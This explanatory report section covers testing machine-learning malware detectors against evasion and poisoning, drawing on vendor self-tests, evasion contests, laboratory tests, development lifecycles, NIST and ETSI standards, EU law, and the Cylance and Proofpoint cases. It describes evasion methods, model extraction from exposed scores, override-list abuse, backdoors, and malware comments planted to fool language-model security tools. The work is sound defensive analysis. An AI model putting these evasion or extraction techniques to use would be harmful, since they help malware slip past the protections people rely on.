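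Raff and colleagues offer a way to calculate whether a robust model is worth having. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *k* the cost of an error on an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, their equation for the point at which the two models cost the same gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

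*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

With an accuracy of 95%, attacks making up 1% of inputs and all errors costing the same, *z* is 0.95 percentage points. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as any other error, *z* rises to 8.7 points. The result therefore depends heavily on a cost ratio that few companies can estimate well. Accuracy is also too crude a measure for malware detection. No customer would accept a product that wrongly blocked an extra 8.7% of harmless files, even if the formula allowed it, so the false-positive limit has to apply separately.

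For most companies, Raff and colleagues recommend ordinary controls before robust models, such as restricting who can query a model, replacing it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of its verdicts. They also note that malware authors can evade antivirus products more easily with ready-made packers than with machine learning. It is therefore a mistake for a team to spend its whole budget on gradient attacks without testing a common packer.

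They make an exception for software that attackers can take apart on their own computers. They cite the antivirus product Cylance, which had a list of features that marked programs as harmless. Attackers could extract the list and add those features to malware. Because anyone could obtain the product, they regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies. The same exception applies to many security products, since they run on customers' computers. A model that runs only on the vendor's servers is less exposed, but the attack on Gmail's file router shows that it loses this protection if the vendor has published the model.

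They also rate poisoning as unrealistic for an average company, which can control where its data comes from. That doesn't apply to antivirus vendors, who train on files that anyone can submit. Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker can also influence how those files are labeled.

The sceptics have a stronger case in network monitoring. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders usually can't inspect or query a company's intrusion detector, and that they can't freely change the features of network traffic because those features depend on each other. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are a more practical threat.

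But an attacker doesn't need a gradient to exploit a weakness that a gradient has revealed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* answers the objection by considering an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, in an otherwise similar search. McFadden and colleagues' results on Android detectors support this answer, since even randomly chosen code fragments got more than half of the malware past the detectors. For a developer who owns the model, computing the gradient is a quick way to find weaknesses that others might find by guessing.

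Recent attacks mostly support the view that real attackers prefer simple methods. Attackers didn't need gradients to write the comments that Cisco Talos and ESET found planted in malware in 2026. The comments also show that attackers now deliberately target AI systems in security products, and that a simple trick can spread quickly once someone has published it. The share of inputs that are attacks can therefore rise sharply after a product ships, although Raff and colleagues treat it as fixed in their formula.

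These cases involve language models, which are unusually easy to attack with text. There is less public evidence about older types of malware detector. CrowdStrike says the criminals behind the Emotet malware evaded fixed detection rules with small, targeted changes, but this doesn't show that they had studied a learned model. Ponte and colleagues note that vendors' secrecy about their products largely prevents outside evaluation, so the companies with the best evidence about real attacks are the least likely to publish it.

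A developer with a limited budget should start with attacks that take almost no effort, such as common packers, padding, copied text and random changes, and run them against the whole product. White-box attacks are worth adding because they are easy for the model's owner to run and help diagnose failures. Repeated adversarial training is much easier to justify for a model that will run on millions of customers' computers than for one that outsiders can neither download nor query.

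## Who carries out the checks

No single group can run all of these checks. The people who train a security model can see everything inside it, but they tend to test for problems they already know about. Customers see little more than the product's verdicts.

| Party | What it can see | Checks it is best placed to run | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Training data, features, parameters and scores | White-box attacks, label audits, regression checks | Attacks they didn't consider when designing the model |
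| Product security engineers | Code, libraries, the build system and each file's route through the product | Fuzzing, scans of model files, forced component failures | Weaknesses the model has learned |
| Internal red team | Whatever the company gives it, up to full access | Attacks on the whole product that combine learned weaknesses with ordinary bugs | Weaknesses that take longer to find than the exercise lasts |
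| Outside researchers | Published models, and whatever they can query or extract | New attack methods and unexpected routes | Anything that runs only on the vendor's servers |
| Independent laboratories | The finished product | Comparisons of several products on the same threats | Which layer failed, and why |
| Customers | Verdicts on their own files | False-positive checks on their own software | Most evasion, and nearly all poisoning |

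### Data scientists and threat researchers at McAfee

A good evasion test needs people who understand the model and people who think like attackers. McAfee paired its Advanced Analytic Team of data scientists with its Advanced Threat Research group. Celeste Fralick, the company's chief data scientist, and Steve Povolny, who led the threat researchers, described the arrangement in the 2020 post that also reported McAfee's Android experiment.

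Their main example of joint work concerned cars. McAfee trained a model to recognise stop signs, spent several months writing code to fool it, and then moved on to speed-limit signs. Tiny changes to a sign could change the speed set by a car's adaptive cruise control. A data scientist might have stopped once the model misread the sign, but the security problem was that the car acted on the reading. Testers of a security product likewise have to check what the rest of the product does when the model gives a wrong verdict.

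McAfee claimed that few other companies could match this combination of skills. It gave no examples of weaknesses the pairing had caught before release, and did not say whether either team could block a release. Trellix, the successor to McAfee's enterprise business, now keeps the post as an archived story, so the post is evidence of how one vendor worked in 2020.

Fralick described the later stages on the podcast Data Science Leaders. McAfee checked that a new model worked inside its product, then alongside other products, and then ran it in "silent mode", which collects results without affecting customers. Silent mode is a good way to find false positives, because customers have programs that no developer has collected, but it tests evasion poorly, since attackers have no reason to adapt to a model that isn't blocking anything yet.

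An internal red team can have the developers' access without their stake in the design, but only if the developers can't narrow its task. A red team told to attack only the malware scanner would have missed the weakness in Gmail's file router. Siva Kumar and colleagues divide the work differently from McAfee. In their approach, developers estimate how much damage an attack would do, and an independent red team tries any means available to learn how likely the attack is to succeed. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues knew of only one company, Facebook, that had started a red team for AI.

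### Kaspersky's attack on its own design

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, published a more detailed account of a self-test in 2021. In *How to confuse antimalware neural networks*, Kaspersky considered three kinds of attacker and tested two. The white-box attacker has extracted the model from a customer's computer. The gray-box attacker knows how the software computes a file's features and can get verdicts, but the model stays on the company's servers. Kaspersky did not test the black-box attacker, who faces a service that receives whole files and does all the computation. The company considered this the hardest case for an attacker and noted that legal and bandwidth limits usually prevent a product from uploading every file.

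The researchers attacked a simple network that they described as "similar to our product model". They trained it on about 300 million files, more than 100 times the number in EMBER2024's training set, and set the threshold to flag one harmless file in 100,000. At that threshold, the network detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection. Few outsiders could reproduce either the training data or such a strict threshold, which is a strong argument for vendors testing their own models.

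In the white-box test, the researchers followed the gradient but changed features only in ways meant to match adding new sections to a program. About 89% of the detected malware then evaded the network. If all those changes worked in real files, the detection rate would fall from 60% to about 7%. Changing only the features that represent text strings was enough for 80% of the files to evade detection. The researchers traced the most influential of these features to actual strings, many of them common in harmless Windows software. This showed the developers which strings the network had learned to associate with harmless software.

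They also looked for a single section that would disguise any malware. An average of the successful sections worked on only 17% of files, and a small set of averages worked on 25% to 30%. An attacker would therefore have to tailor the changes to most files, at least with this method.

For the gray-box test, the testers built substitute networks with different numbers and sizes of layers. They trained these on new files labelled with verdicts from either the original network or the full antivirus product. Attacks developed on the substitutes transferred about as well as the white-box attack, and sometimes better, though they needed more steps. A white-box attacker could build the same substitutes, so full access should never give a worse result. The white-box search evidently missed the best available changes, so its 89% result may understate the weakness.

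The figure may also be too high, because the researchers altered lists of features without showing that the corresponding programs would run. They changed one string feature at a time, although adding a real string usually changes several. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records the gray-box test as an attack on one of Kaspersky's own models, but Kaspersky's article describes the network only as similar to one of its models.

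Kaspersky argued that fooling the network would not by itself get malware past its products, because they have other layers of protection. This is plausible, but the company didn't say how much of the altered malware the full product detected, which is what a customer would most want to know. Its account of failed defences is more convincing, since a vendor has little reason to invent failures. Two methods, one of which added noise during training, did not protect the network. A third detected half the altered files but also mistook about 10% of unaltered malware for altered files.

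### Contests for outside attackers

Outside researchers seldom get both a model and permission to attack it. In 2019 the security vendor Endgame offered both in a contest it ran with the test laboratory MRG Effitas and the sandbox maker VMRay. According to Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received 50 malicious Windows files and full access to three open models: EMBER's tree model, MalConv, and a version of MalConv that uses only evidence of malice. They had to alter the files to evade the models while keeping the malware working.

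MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one model. Two contestants reached the maximum of 150 points, with one point for each combination of file and model. The first to do so was William Fleshman, whose 2018 paper with Raff and others had called learned models "truly immune" to a set of random changes.

The organisers had lowered the thresholds until the models detected all 50 original files, which made the two neural networks wrongly flag more than half of all harmless files. No vendor could sell such a detector, but the low thresholds also made evasion harder, so the result is strong evidence against those models. It is much weaker evidence about commercial products, because they have other layers of defence and Endgame did not enter the learned scanner it sold.

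For the 2020 competition, the organisers hid two of the three models and invited people to submit detectors as well as attacks. They received two working detectors, and five of about 60 registered contestants evaded at least one model. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that a serious error made the system accept every altered file as working for the last five days, even if the file crashed. Correcting the error changed the winner. First place went to Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, who already knew one of the hidden detectors because they had submitted it.

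One of the organisers also compared a winning entry with a much simpler method, wrapping the files in an ordinary self-extracting archive. On ten of the contest's files, the products on VirusTotal had an average detection rate of 79%. It fell to 62% for the winning entry's versions and to 53% for the archived copies. Ten files are too few to rank the two methods reliably.

In the 2021 contest, the leading attackers each got between 25 and 32 of the original malware samples past every detector. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that six submitted detectors kept false positives below 1%, and that the best of them missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 altered files. This low miss rate made the contest appear to go much better for defenders, but it is low because it counts every failed attempt, including those by weak contestants. The attack success rate, which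 counts original files instead of attempts, would be a better measure.

These contests also did not strictly separate outsiders from vendors. Two Kaspersky employees won the 2021 phishing contest, and Ceschin and Botacin won both the attack and defence sides of the malware contest. CUJO AI attributed part of the pair's advantage as attackers to knowledge of their own detector.

A successor competition in 2025 replaced human attackers with standard attacks run by the organisers. It tested Android detectors on newer apps than those in their training data, and its two attack tracks required a false-positive rate of at most 1%. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the entry that won the track with the best-informed attacker, who knew the features and could query the detector without limit. The table gives detection rates.

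| Detector | Unaltered malware | Up to 100 feature values changed | Apps altered without knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM, an earlier robust design | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| DREBIN, an older linear model | 77.3% | 0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust was not an official entry in the contest that produced the results in the last column. Its developers had also chosen training settings by measuring how well candidate models resisted the kind of attack used for the middle column. Fixed attacks make results easy to compare, but they let defenders prepare for those specific attacks. Human contestants are less predictable, although their success depends on who enters and how much time they have.

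### What independent laboratories test

Independent laboratories test products in roughly the form customers receive them. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and laboratories, describes one such test in *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026). The test exposed products from 15 Windows security brands to the same threats, including targeted attacks built from well-established techniques. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) explains that the laboratory follows an attack from the first break-in to later stages such as data theft.

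Of the public tests, those that run the whole product come closest to a customer's experience, but a vendor can learn little from them about a particular model. If signatures block every malicious file, the vendor can't tell from the results whether the model would have caught any of them. Fresh samples help, since no vendor can have a signature for the exact file. MRG Effitas' *Android 360 Degree Assessment Programme* (2026) combines malware found in circulation with samples made for the test.

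Laboratories also have trouble measuring very low false-positive rates. AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2026* (2026) used over 3,000 malicious Android apps and 500 harmless ones. If a product flags none of 500 harmless apps, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Confirming Kaspersky's target of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless files with no false alarms.

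Laboratories have begun to test AI security products too. SecureIQLab published its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* in March 2026. AMTSO's *Documents* page records that it adopted guidelines in September for testing products that protect AI agents, which are systems that can use tools and act for a user. Under the June draft, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), testers judge whether the product protected the user, whatever technique it used. An attack counts only if it would do harm with the product switched off, so the product gets no credit when the AI model refuses a malicious instruction by itself.

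The draft excludes poisoning and backdoors when a test does not exercise an agent's behaviour, so a product could do well without anyone having examined its training data. Testers are also hard to separate from vendors, as the draft's contributors include employees of the antivirus makers Gen Digital, Avira and F-Secure as well as the laboratories AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. Vendors know where tests go wrong, but they also benefit from rules that suit their products. Under the draft, testers should prefer evidence they can observe over vendors' assertions, and should not rely too heavily on attack scenarios from any one vendor.

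### Microsoft's interviews in 2020

In 2020, few companies did any of this work. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Only three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Five had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems.

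The paper's introduction reports that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools. Its findings give the count as 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer satisfactorily. The counts agree if the first treats those three as lacking the tools, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The interviews also showed why teams can leave this work to others. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow already protected models against attack. Organisations that rented models expected the provider to have made them robust. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the category that includes evasion.

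The sample was small, left out start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe, so its results were never a reliable estimate for the whole industry. They are also six years old, and public guidance has since become much more demanding. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* call for annual assessments by qualified independent assessors, including adversarial testing. Such guidance does not show how many companies follow it.

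### What a buyer can verify

At a 2019 workshop of the US National Academies, Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa said that AI vendors were continuing a long tradition of software without useful product evaluations. Phil Venables, then at Goldman Sachs, suggested that vendors supply something like a bill of materials, a list of a product's components, so that buyers could check what the AI contributed. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) also reports that Sven Krasser, a scientist at the vendor CrowdStrike, complained that many products claimed to use machine learning but barely did. But Krasser thought buyers should care more about how well a product worked than about its methods.

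The technical part of Venables's proposal is now practical. CycloneDX, a common format for software bills of materials, has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and its rival SPDX since 2024. A bill of materials in either format can list the model, its version, its training data and the libraries it needs. This helps a buyer find out whether a newly discovered library flaw affects the product, but it doesn't show how well the model resists attack. It may also help attackers, who could learn from it which public model to practise on as a substitute for the product.

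Moore's complaint still partly holds. Laboratories regularly publish comparisons of whole products, but buyers still can't compare most vendors' own accuracy figures. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) re-examined learned Android malware detectors and built a simple one that judged apps by their package names. It performed about as well as the leading research tools, and sometimes better. Tegegn and Rubin call comparisons of reported accuracy "practically meaningless" unless the figures come from exactly the same apps.

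Very large buyers can ask to take part in testing before the product is finished. The US Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025) recommends involving test teams early in development. Most customers lack that bargaining power. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed a compromise based on the transparency centres where Microsoft, Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors inspect source code in a secure facility. A similar centre for models could give an outside specialist white-box access without publishing the parameters. Visitors would need to run their own attacks on the model that ships, as well as read the code.

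An ordinary buyer can run a product for a few weeks in a mode that raises alerts but blocks nothing, and count how often it flags the buyer's own software. To learn how well the product resists evasion, the buyer has to rely on other people's tests. It is worth asking the vendor who ran and paid for those tests, which attacks they used, how many original files they started with, and whether the tested model and threshold are the ones on sale.

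## Where the checks fit in the development lifecycle, standards and law

A check is only useful if someone runs it while there is still time to act on the result. In an SDL, each check needs an event that triggers it, an output that later stages can use, and an owner who is responsible for it. The table shows one workable arrangement for a hypothetical detector that scores Windows programs on customers' computers and is retrained by its vendor every week on newly collected files.

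| Stage | Check | Trigger | Output | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Define the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes | New product, or a new kind of file to scan | Attacker description, false-positive limit, release limits | Product security engineers |
| Design | Force each component to fail; list features that attackers can change cheaply | New component, feature or file route | List of dependencies, with a decision on each | Model developers, with an outside reviewer |
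| Data collection | Record provenance, audit labels, limit near-duplicates | Every batch; a deeper audit for a new source | Approved dataset and list of rejected files | Threat researchers |
| Training | Scan downloaded models and libraries; try planted backdoors | Every run for scans; a new filter or model type for backdoors | Signed model with a record of its data, code and settings | Model developers and build engineers |
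| Verification | Attack the model and the whole product; compare verdicts with the current release | Every new model for quick tests; major changes for the rest | Results for each attack and budget, plus new evasive files | Testers and the internal red team |
| Release | Apply the release gate; rehearse a return to the old model | Completed test results | Approval or refusal, and an archived old model | Senior person responsible for product security |
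| Response | Reproduce reported evasions and find their cause | Report from outside, or a newly published attack | Temporary protection, repaired model, new regression test | Security response team |

Decisions made at the requirements stage are expensive to change. This detector runs on customers' computers, so its developers should assume from the start that attackers can extract the model. That assumption rules out any defence that depends on secret parameters, and it justifies paying for white-box tests later.

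How a product handles failures is easiest to change during design. If a reviewer notices then that the product passes every file that crashes its emulator, an engineer can correct a few lines before anyone depends on that behavior. After release, the same correction could start blocking harmless programs that have always crashed the emulator.

The response team depends on records from much earlier stages. If the detector starts letting one malware family through, the team needs to know which training files caused this. Storing the features of every training file takes little space. A dataset the size of EMBER2024's, with 2.6 million files and 2,568 numbers per file, needs about 27 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The vendor should keep the original files too, because a later version of the feature extractor may extract different features from them.

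### A new model every week

Ordinary software reviews are designed for products that don't change during the review. If a full review of the detector takes three weeks, three newer models are ready before it ends, and the review's results describe a model that customers no longer run.

The speed of a test depends largely on how much of the product it includes. Suppose a query-based attack uses 500 queries on each of 300 files, or 150,000 in all. If the model takes 10 milliseconds to score a file, the attack needs about 25 minutes of scoring time. If every query also has to wait 8.1 seconds for an emulator report, the time Ponte and colleagues measured for OBELISK, the attack takes two weeks on one machine. The model-only test can run after every retraining, but the test with the emulator needs many machines or can run only occasionally.

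For the weekly model, a sensible quick set would be to:

- score every saved evasive file and every program on the watch list;
- measure detection and false positives on newer files, and compare verdicts with the current release file by file;
- run one or two automated attacks on the model with a small, fixed budget;
- verify the model's signature, its library versions and any constraints that a certificate relies on.

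Major changes should trigger a review by people, including attacks adapted to a new defence, tests of every route through the product, poisoning trials and red-team exercises. Major changes include new features, a new type of model, a new data source, a new way of combining layers, and any large change in behaviour, whatever its cause. For example, the vendor could require a full review whenever a new model's verdicts differ from the previous model's on more than 0.5% of a fixed set of files. That rule would catch a supposedly routine retraining that changed the model's behaviour unexpectedly.

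Small losses can also build up without failing any weekly test. If the gate allows each model to miss 1% of the malware that its predecessor caught, and each model loses different files for good, then after 52 weeks the product could miss

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

of the malware it caught at the start. This is a worst case, since later models usually recover some files, but comparing each model only with the previous one would not reveal it. The tester should also compare every new model with a fixed release from, say, a year earlier.

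Weekly testing also gives a weak model 52 chances a year to pass by luck. A persistent weakness is easier to see in several weeks of combined results than in one week's.

An outbreak of new ransomware may not leave time for even the quick tests. The vendor can then release a signature within hours and keep the model on its normal schedule, so it can protect customers without skipping tests.

### Microsoft's gaps, bug bar and new SDL

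Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft had identified many of these problems by 2020. Alongside the interviews covered earlier, they listed 12 gaps in the SDL as it applied to machine learning. Five are in development, three in preparing for deployment, and four in responding when a system is under attack.

The development gaps have narrowed most. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, like the ATT&CK catalogue that analysts used for ordinary intrusions. MITRE, the non-profit behind ATT&CK, now maintains one called ATLAS. Siva Kumar and colleagues also urged developers to run automated attack tools, which already existed in 2020, in the same pipeline that builds and tests their software. The weekly tests described above do this.

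Their logging proposal is still worth copying. Developers would carry out each attack they consider harmful, then check whether the logged events can be traced back to it. For the Windows detector, a tester could run a query-based attack from an ordinary customer account and ask an analyst to find it. If the logs contain only final verdicts, the analyst may see what look like a few hundred unrelated, harmless files instead of one malicious file changing step by step.

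The four gaps concerning live attacks were in scoring weaknesses, responding to incidents, investigating causes and repairing models. Microsoft's AI bug bar addresses the scoring gap. A bug bar is a table that sets the severity of each kind of flaw in advance, so that a team under deadline pressure can't argue every case from scratch. The AI version, published as *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, has categories for poisoned models and for altered inputs that make a model give wrong outputs, including evasion attacks. For altered inputs, the severity depends on how the product uses the output.

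A vendor of malware detectors therefore has to define its own severity ratings. It might rate an evasion as critical if an easy change gets unrelated malware families past the whole product, and as moderate if the change works on only one family. It might rate an evasion as low if it gets past the model but other layers reliably stop it, with a note to recheck the rating whenever those layers change. The vendor can then refuse to ship any model with a known critical weakness.

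In February 2026, Microsoft announced an expanded Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) for AI in *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*. It names six new areas of guidance: threat modelling, monitoring, protection of AI memory, the identity and permissions of agents, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. Most of these suit assistants and agents better than malware classifiers, and none is specifically about evasion tests. Threat modelling could lead a team to run such tests, but the announcement doesn't specify which attacks to use, the attacker's budget or a pass mark.

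Other parts apply directly, including Microsoft's position that training data and model parameters should have the same protection as source code. Its example is a backdoor that makes a login system accept anyone who shows it a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. Microsoft also acknowledges that model updates outpace traditional reviews and leave less time for testing, and it recommends faster feedback, more monitoring and security controls that teams revise as they go. For a security product, however, monitoring after release finds a weakness only once customers are exposed to it.

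### A NIST profile written for larger models

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024; NIST SP 800-218A) gives the most detailed official list of development tasks. It adds AI tasks to NIST's general framework for secure software development. It covers models that generate content and dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that someone could put to dangerous uses. It applies to a product built on a large language model, but a vendor whose product scores Windows files with a tree model can follow it only by analogy.

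Several of the tasks carry over easily:

- **Data (PW.3):** look for signs of poisoning before training, record where data came from, and include adversarial examples in training and testing.
- **Testing (PW.8):** include models in security testing, such as red teaming and adversarial tests, and test again after every retraining or new data source.
- **Release (PS.2 and PS.3):** supply hashes or signatures for the model, and archive what is needed to investigate it later.
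- **Response (RV.1 and RV.2):** cover model weaknesses in the disclosure policy, and decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier one.

The profile gives high priority to checking data for poisoning but medium priority to adversarial examples in the training and test data. That ranking may be reasonable for a chatbot, but a malware detector faces people who change their files specifically to get past it, so its developer should give adversarial examples a higher priority. Booth and colleagues expect such adjustments and describe the profile as a starting point, not a checklist.

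Some of the advice would do harm if a vendor followed it literally. Booth and colleagues recommend validating a model's inputs and cleaning or dropping those with problems. But a malware scanner receives malformed files all the time, often because an attacker made them that way. If it drops them without blocking them, it repeats the mistake that accounted for half of SLIFER's misses. Booth and colleagues also suggest checking that a model does not make significant security decisions without a human in the loop. A detector that blocks files in milliseconds has to make those decisions on its own, because it would protect nobody if it waited for approval.

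The profile also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. For the invented detector, that leaves out silent-mode trials, threshold changes on customers' computers and much of the daily monitoring. The profile was a response to a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST still lists the profile as one of the sources for its next set of AI security controls.

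### NIST's unfinished overlays and ETSI's finished standard

Those controls might eventually fit a malware classifier better, because one planned volume covers predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of that volume. Its two examples are a system that predicts when machinery needs maintenance and one that screens job applicants. The volume is for organisations that use such models, and a separate one is planned for developers. One control proposed in the outline closely resembles a release gate, since NIST does not expect anyone to deploy a model that fails the organisation's own quality metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks.

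NIST had planned to publish a full draft by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In early December, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the outline for this volume. NIST retitled the page in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks. A bulletin from NIST (2026) announced a draft on 9 November that focuses on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December.

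The European standards organisation ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. It defines an AI system broadly enough to include a malware classifier. The standard requires developers to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and to put every model through a security assessment before release. It recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills.

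ETSI also requires a developer who can't remove a weakness to tell the organisation that operates the system, which must then tell its users. The Windows detector's vendor, for example, might disclose that a certain packer sharply reduces detection and advise customers to block programs that use it. This would help customers, but attackers would also learn from a careless notice which packer to use.

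| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Fit with a malware classifier | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | Final | By analogy only, unless the product uses a generative or very large model | After every retraining or new data source |
| NIST's predictive AI volume | Outline | Right type of model, but written for its users | At deployment, after significant changes and at set intervals |
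| ETSI's AI standard | Final | Within its scope | After major updates |

None of the three defines a major or significant change for a product that retrains weekly, so the vendor has to write its own definition. ETSI's standard also requires the operator to tell users before it updates a model, which suits such a product badly because customers would soon ignore a weekly notice. A permanent notice about routine updates, with a separate message for major ones, would be a more sensible way to comply.

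A vendor could meet the testing requirements in all three documents with a weak attack, since none prescribes an attack method, a budget or a robust detection rate. A statement that a product follows one of them therefore shows that the vendor has a process, but the buyer still needs the test results.

### Antivirus under the Cyber Resilience Act

These documents are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them mandatory. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which entered into force in December 2024, is binding on companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. As adopted, it required manufacturers to report, from 11 September 2026, vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and it applies in full from 11 December 2027. Companies that breach its main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

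The Act puts security products in stricter classes than ordinary software. The law firm CMS explains in *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* that antivirus tools and SIEM systems, which collect and analyse security events, belong to class I of "important" products. Their makers can assess themselves if they fully apply the relevant European standards, and otherwise need an outside assessor. Intrusion detection and prevention systems belong to class II, which always requires an outside assessment.

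A product's class depends on its core function, so an antivirus program does not move to class II just because it includes an intrusion-prevention feature. The European Commission has since published technical descriptions of each category, which took effect on 21 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories*. The European Union's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) defines a product to include its remote data processing. A vendor that moves its model from customers' computers to its own servers can therefore still be responsible for that model under the Act.

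The standard that antivirus makers would use for self-assessment is not finished. In July 2026, ETSI put its draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), out for public comment and a vote. The technical requirements have headings such as security updates, access control, integrity, availability and monitoring. No heading covers detection rates or malware altered to evade a model, although the draft's list of threats includes advanced techniques used by attackers. This structure reflects product security law's usual aim of stopping attackers from breaking into or disabling the product itself.

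### Is an evasion an "exploitable vulnerability"?

Annex I of the Act, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". If an evasion counts as one, a vendor that finds a way past its own detector has to fix it before release.

The Act broadly defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". A good evasion test applies nearly the same criterion. A file that runs, does its harm and gets past the whole product at the threshold it ships with appears to meet the Act's definition. A changed list of features with no working file behind it does not, because no adversary can use it.

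But every detector misses some malware. If each miss were an exploitable vulnerability, no vendor could lawfully sell antivirus software, and the vendors that tested most thoroughly would know of the most violations. The Act also leaves room for judgement, because it applies this requirement "where applicable" and on the basis of a risk assessment. One could also argue that a scanner that misses a file has performed badly but has not been compromised.

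Whether a missed detection counts as a vulnerability arguably depends on how general the weakness is. Missing one unfamiliar malicious program because it scores below the threshold is an ordinary error. If a simple change reliably gets unrelated malware past the product, that is much closer to what security engineers mean by a vulnerability, even though the weakness comes from training and not from a faulty line of code. This is an interpretation, since the definitions do not mention learned models or detection errors. A cautious vendor would treat such general evasions as vulnerabilities and record in its risk assessment why it accepts any that remain.

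The reporting duty needs a similar boundary. According to *Actively exploited vulnerability*, a manufacturer that learns of active exploitation must notify the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours, then send more information at 72 hours and again after a fix. Antivirus companies find malware that got past their products every day. They could not investigate and report every such file as an exploited vulnerability, and the authorities would learn little if they did. A report would be much more useful if attackers were all adding the same text to get past one vendor's model.

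*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the EU's concept with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that the US government tracks. The US catalogue lists only flaws that have a CVE entry. The EU definition doesn't require one, so a learned weakness without an entry could still require a report in Europe.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but a malware detector is not usually a high-risk system. The closest high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, and the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A security feature inside another high-risk system might still fall under that system's duties. The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially. A security vendor that merely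 builds a product on such a model does not normally take on that duty.

### Cylance and Proofpoint in 2019

In two cases from 2019, outsiders found weaknesses in machine-learning security products before the vendors did. In July, the security company Skylight Cyber published an attack on the antivirus product made by Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought earlier that year. The researchers took the product apart and found that it overrode the model's score and passed any file that closely resembled certain trusted programs. One of those programs was a popular game, so the researchers added text from the game to malware without changing what the malware did.

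Skylight tried the method on ten of the month's most common malware programs, and it worked on all of them. It also worked on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. BlackBerry confirmed the weakness but disputed that it was universal, because it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. It updated its cloud service first, then customers' computers.

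Teams often use an override list to deal with false alarms, and could easily add one without thinking of it as a change to the model. Under the lifecycle above, the list would count as a new component and trigger a design review. The reviewer would ask whether an attacker could make malware look like a program on the list. A white-box test of the model alone might have missed the problem, because the override was applied after the model produced its score.

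NIST's taxonomy gives the Proofpoint case as an example of model extraction. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, where recipients could read them. Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to learn which words improved a message's score. They could then write emails that the real filter rated more favourably.

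A developer could have found this weakness by listing every output that leaves the product and asking what an attacker could learn from each. ETSI's 2025 standard now recommends checking that outputs don't let users reverse engineer the non-public parts of a model. Removing detailed scores makes copying the model harder but does not prevent it, as Kaspersky found with substitutes trained only on verdicts.

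### Why CVE entries and patches fit poorly

The Proofpoint weakness received a CVE entry, CVE-2019-20634. CVE entries ordinarily name the affected versions of a program, so that customers can check theirs and update if needed. This one lists Proofpoint Email Protection "through 2019-09-08". A date is a sensible substitute when a service changes continuously, but customers cannot learn from it which model was running or whether a later one had the same weakness.

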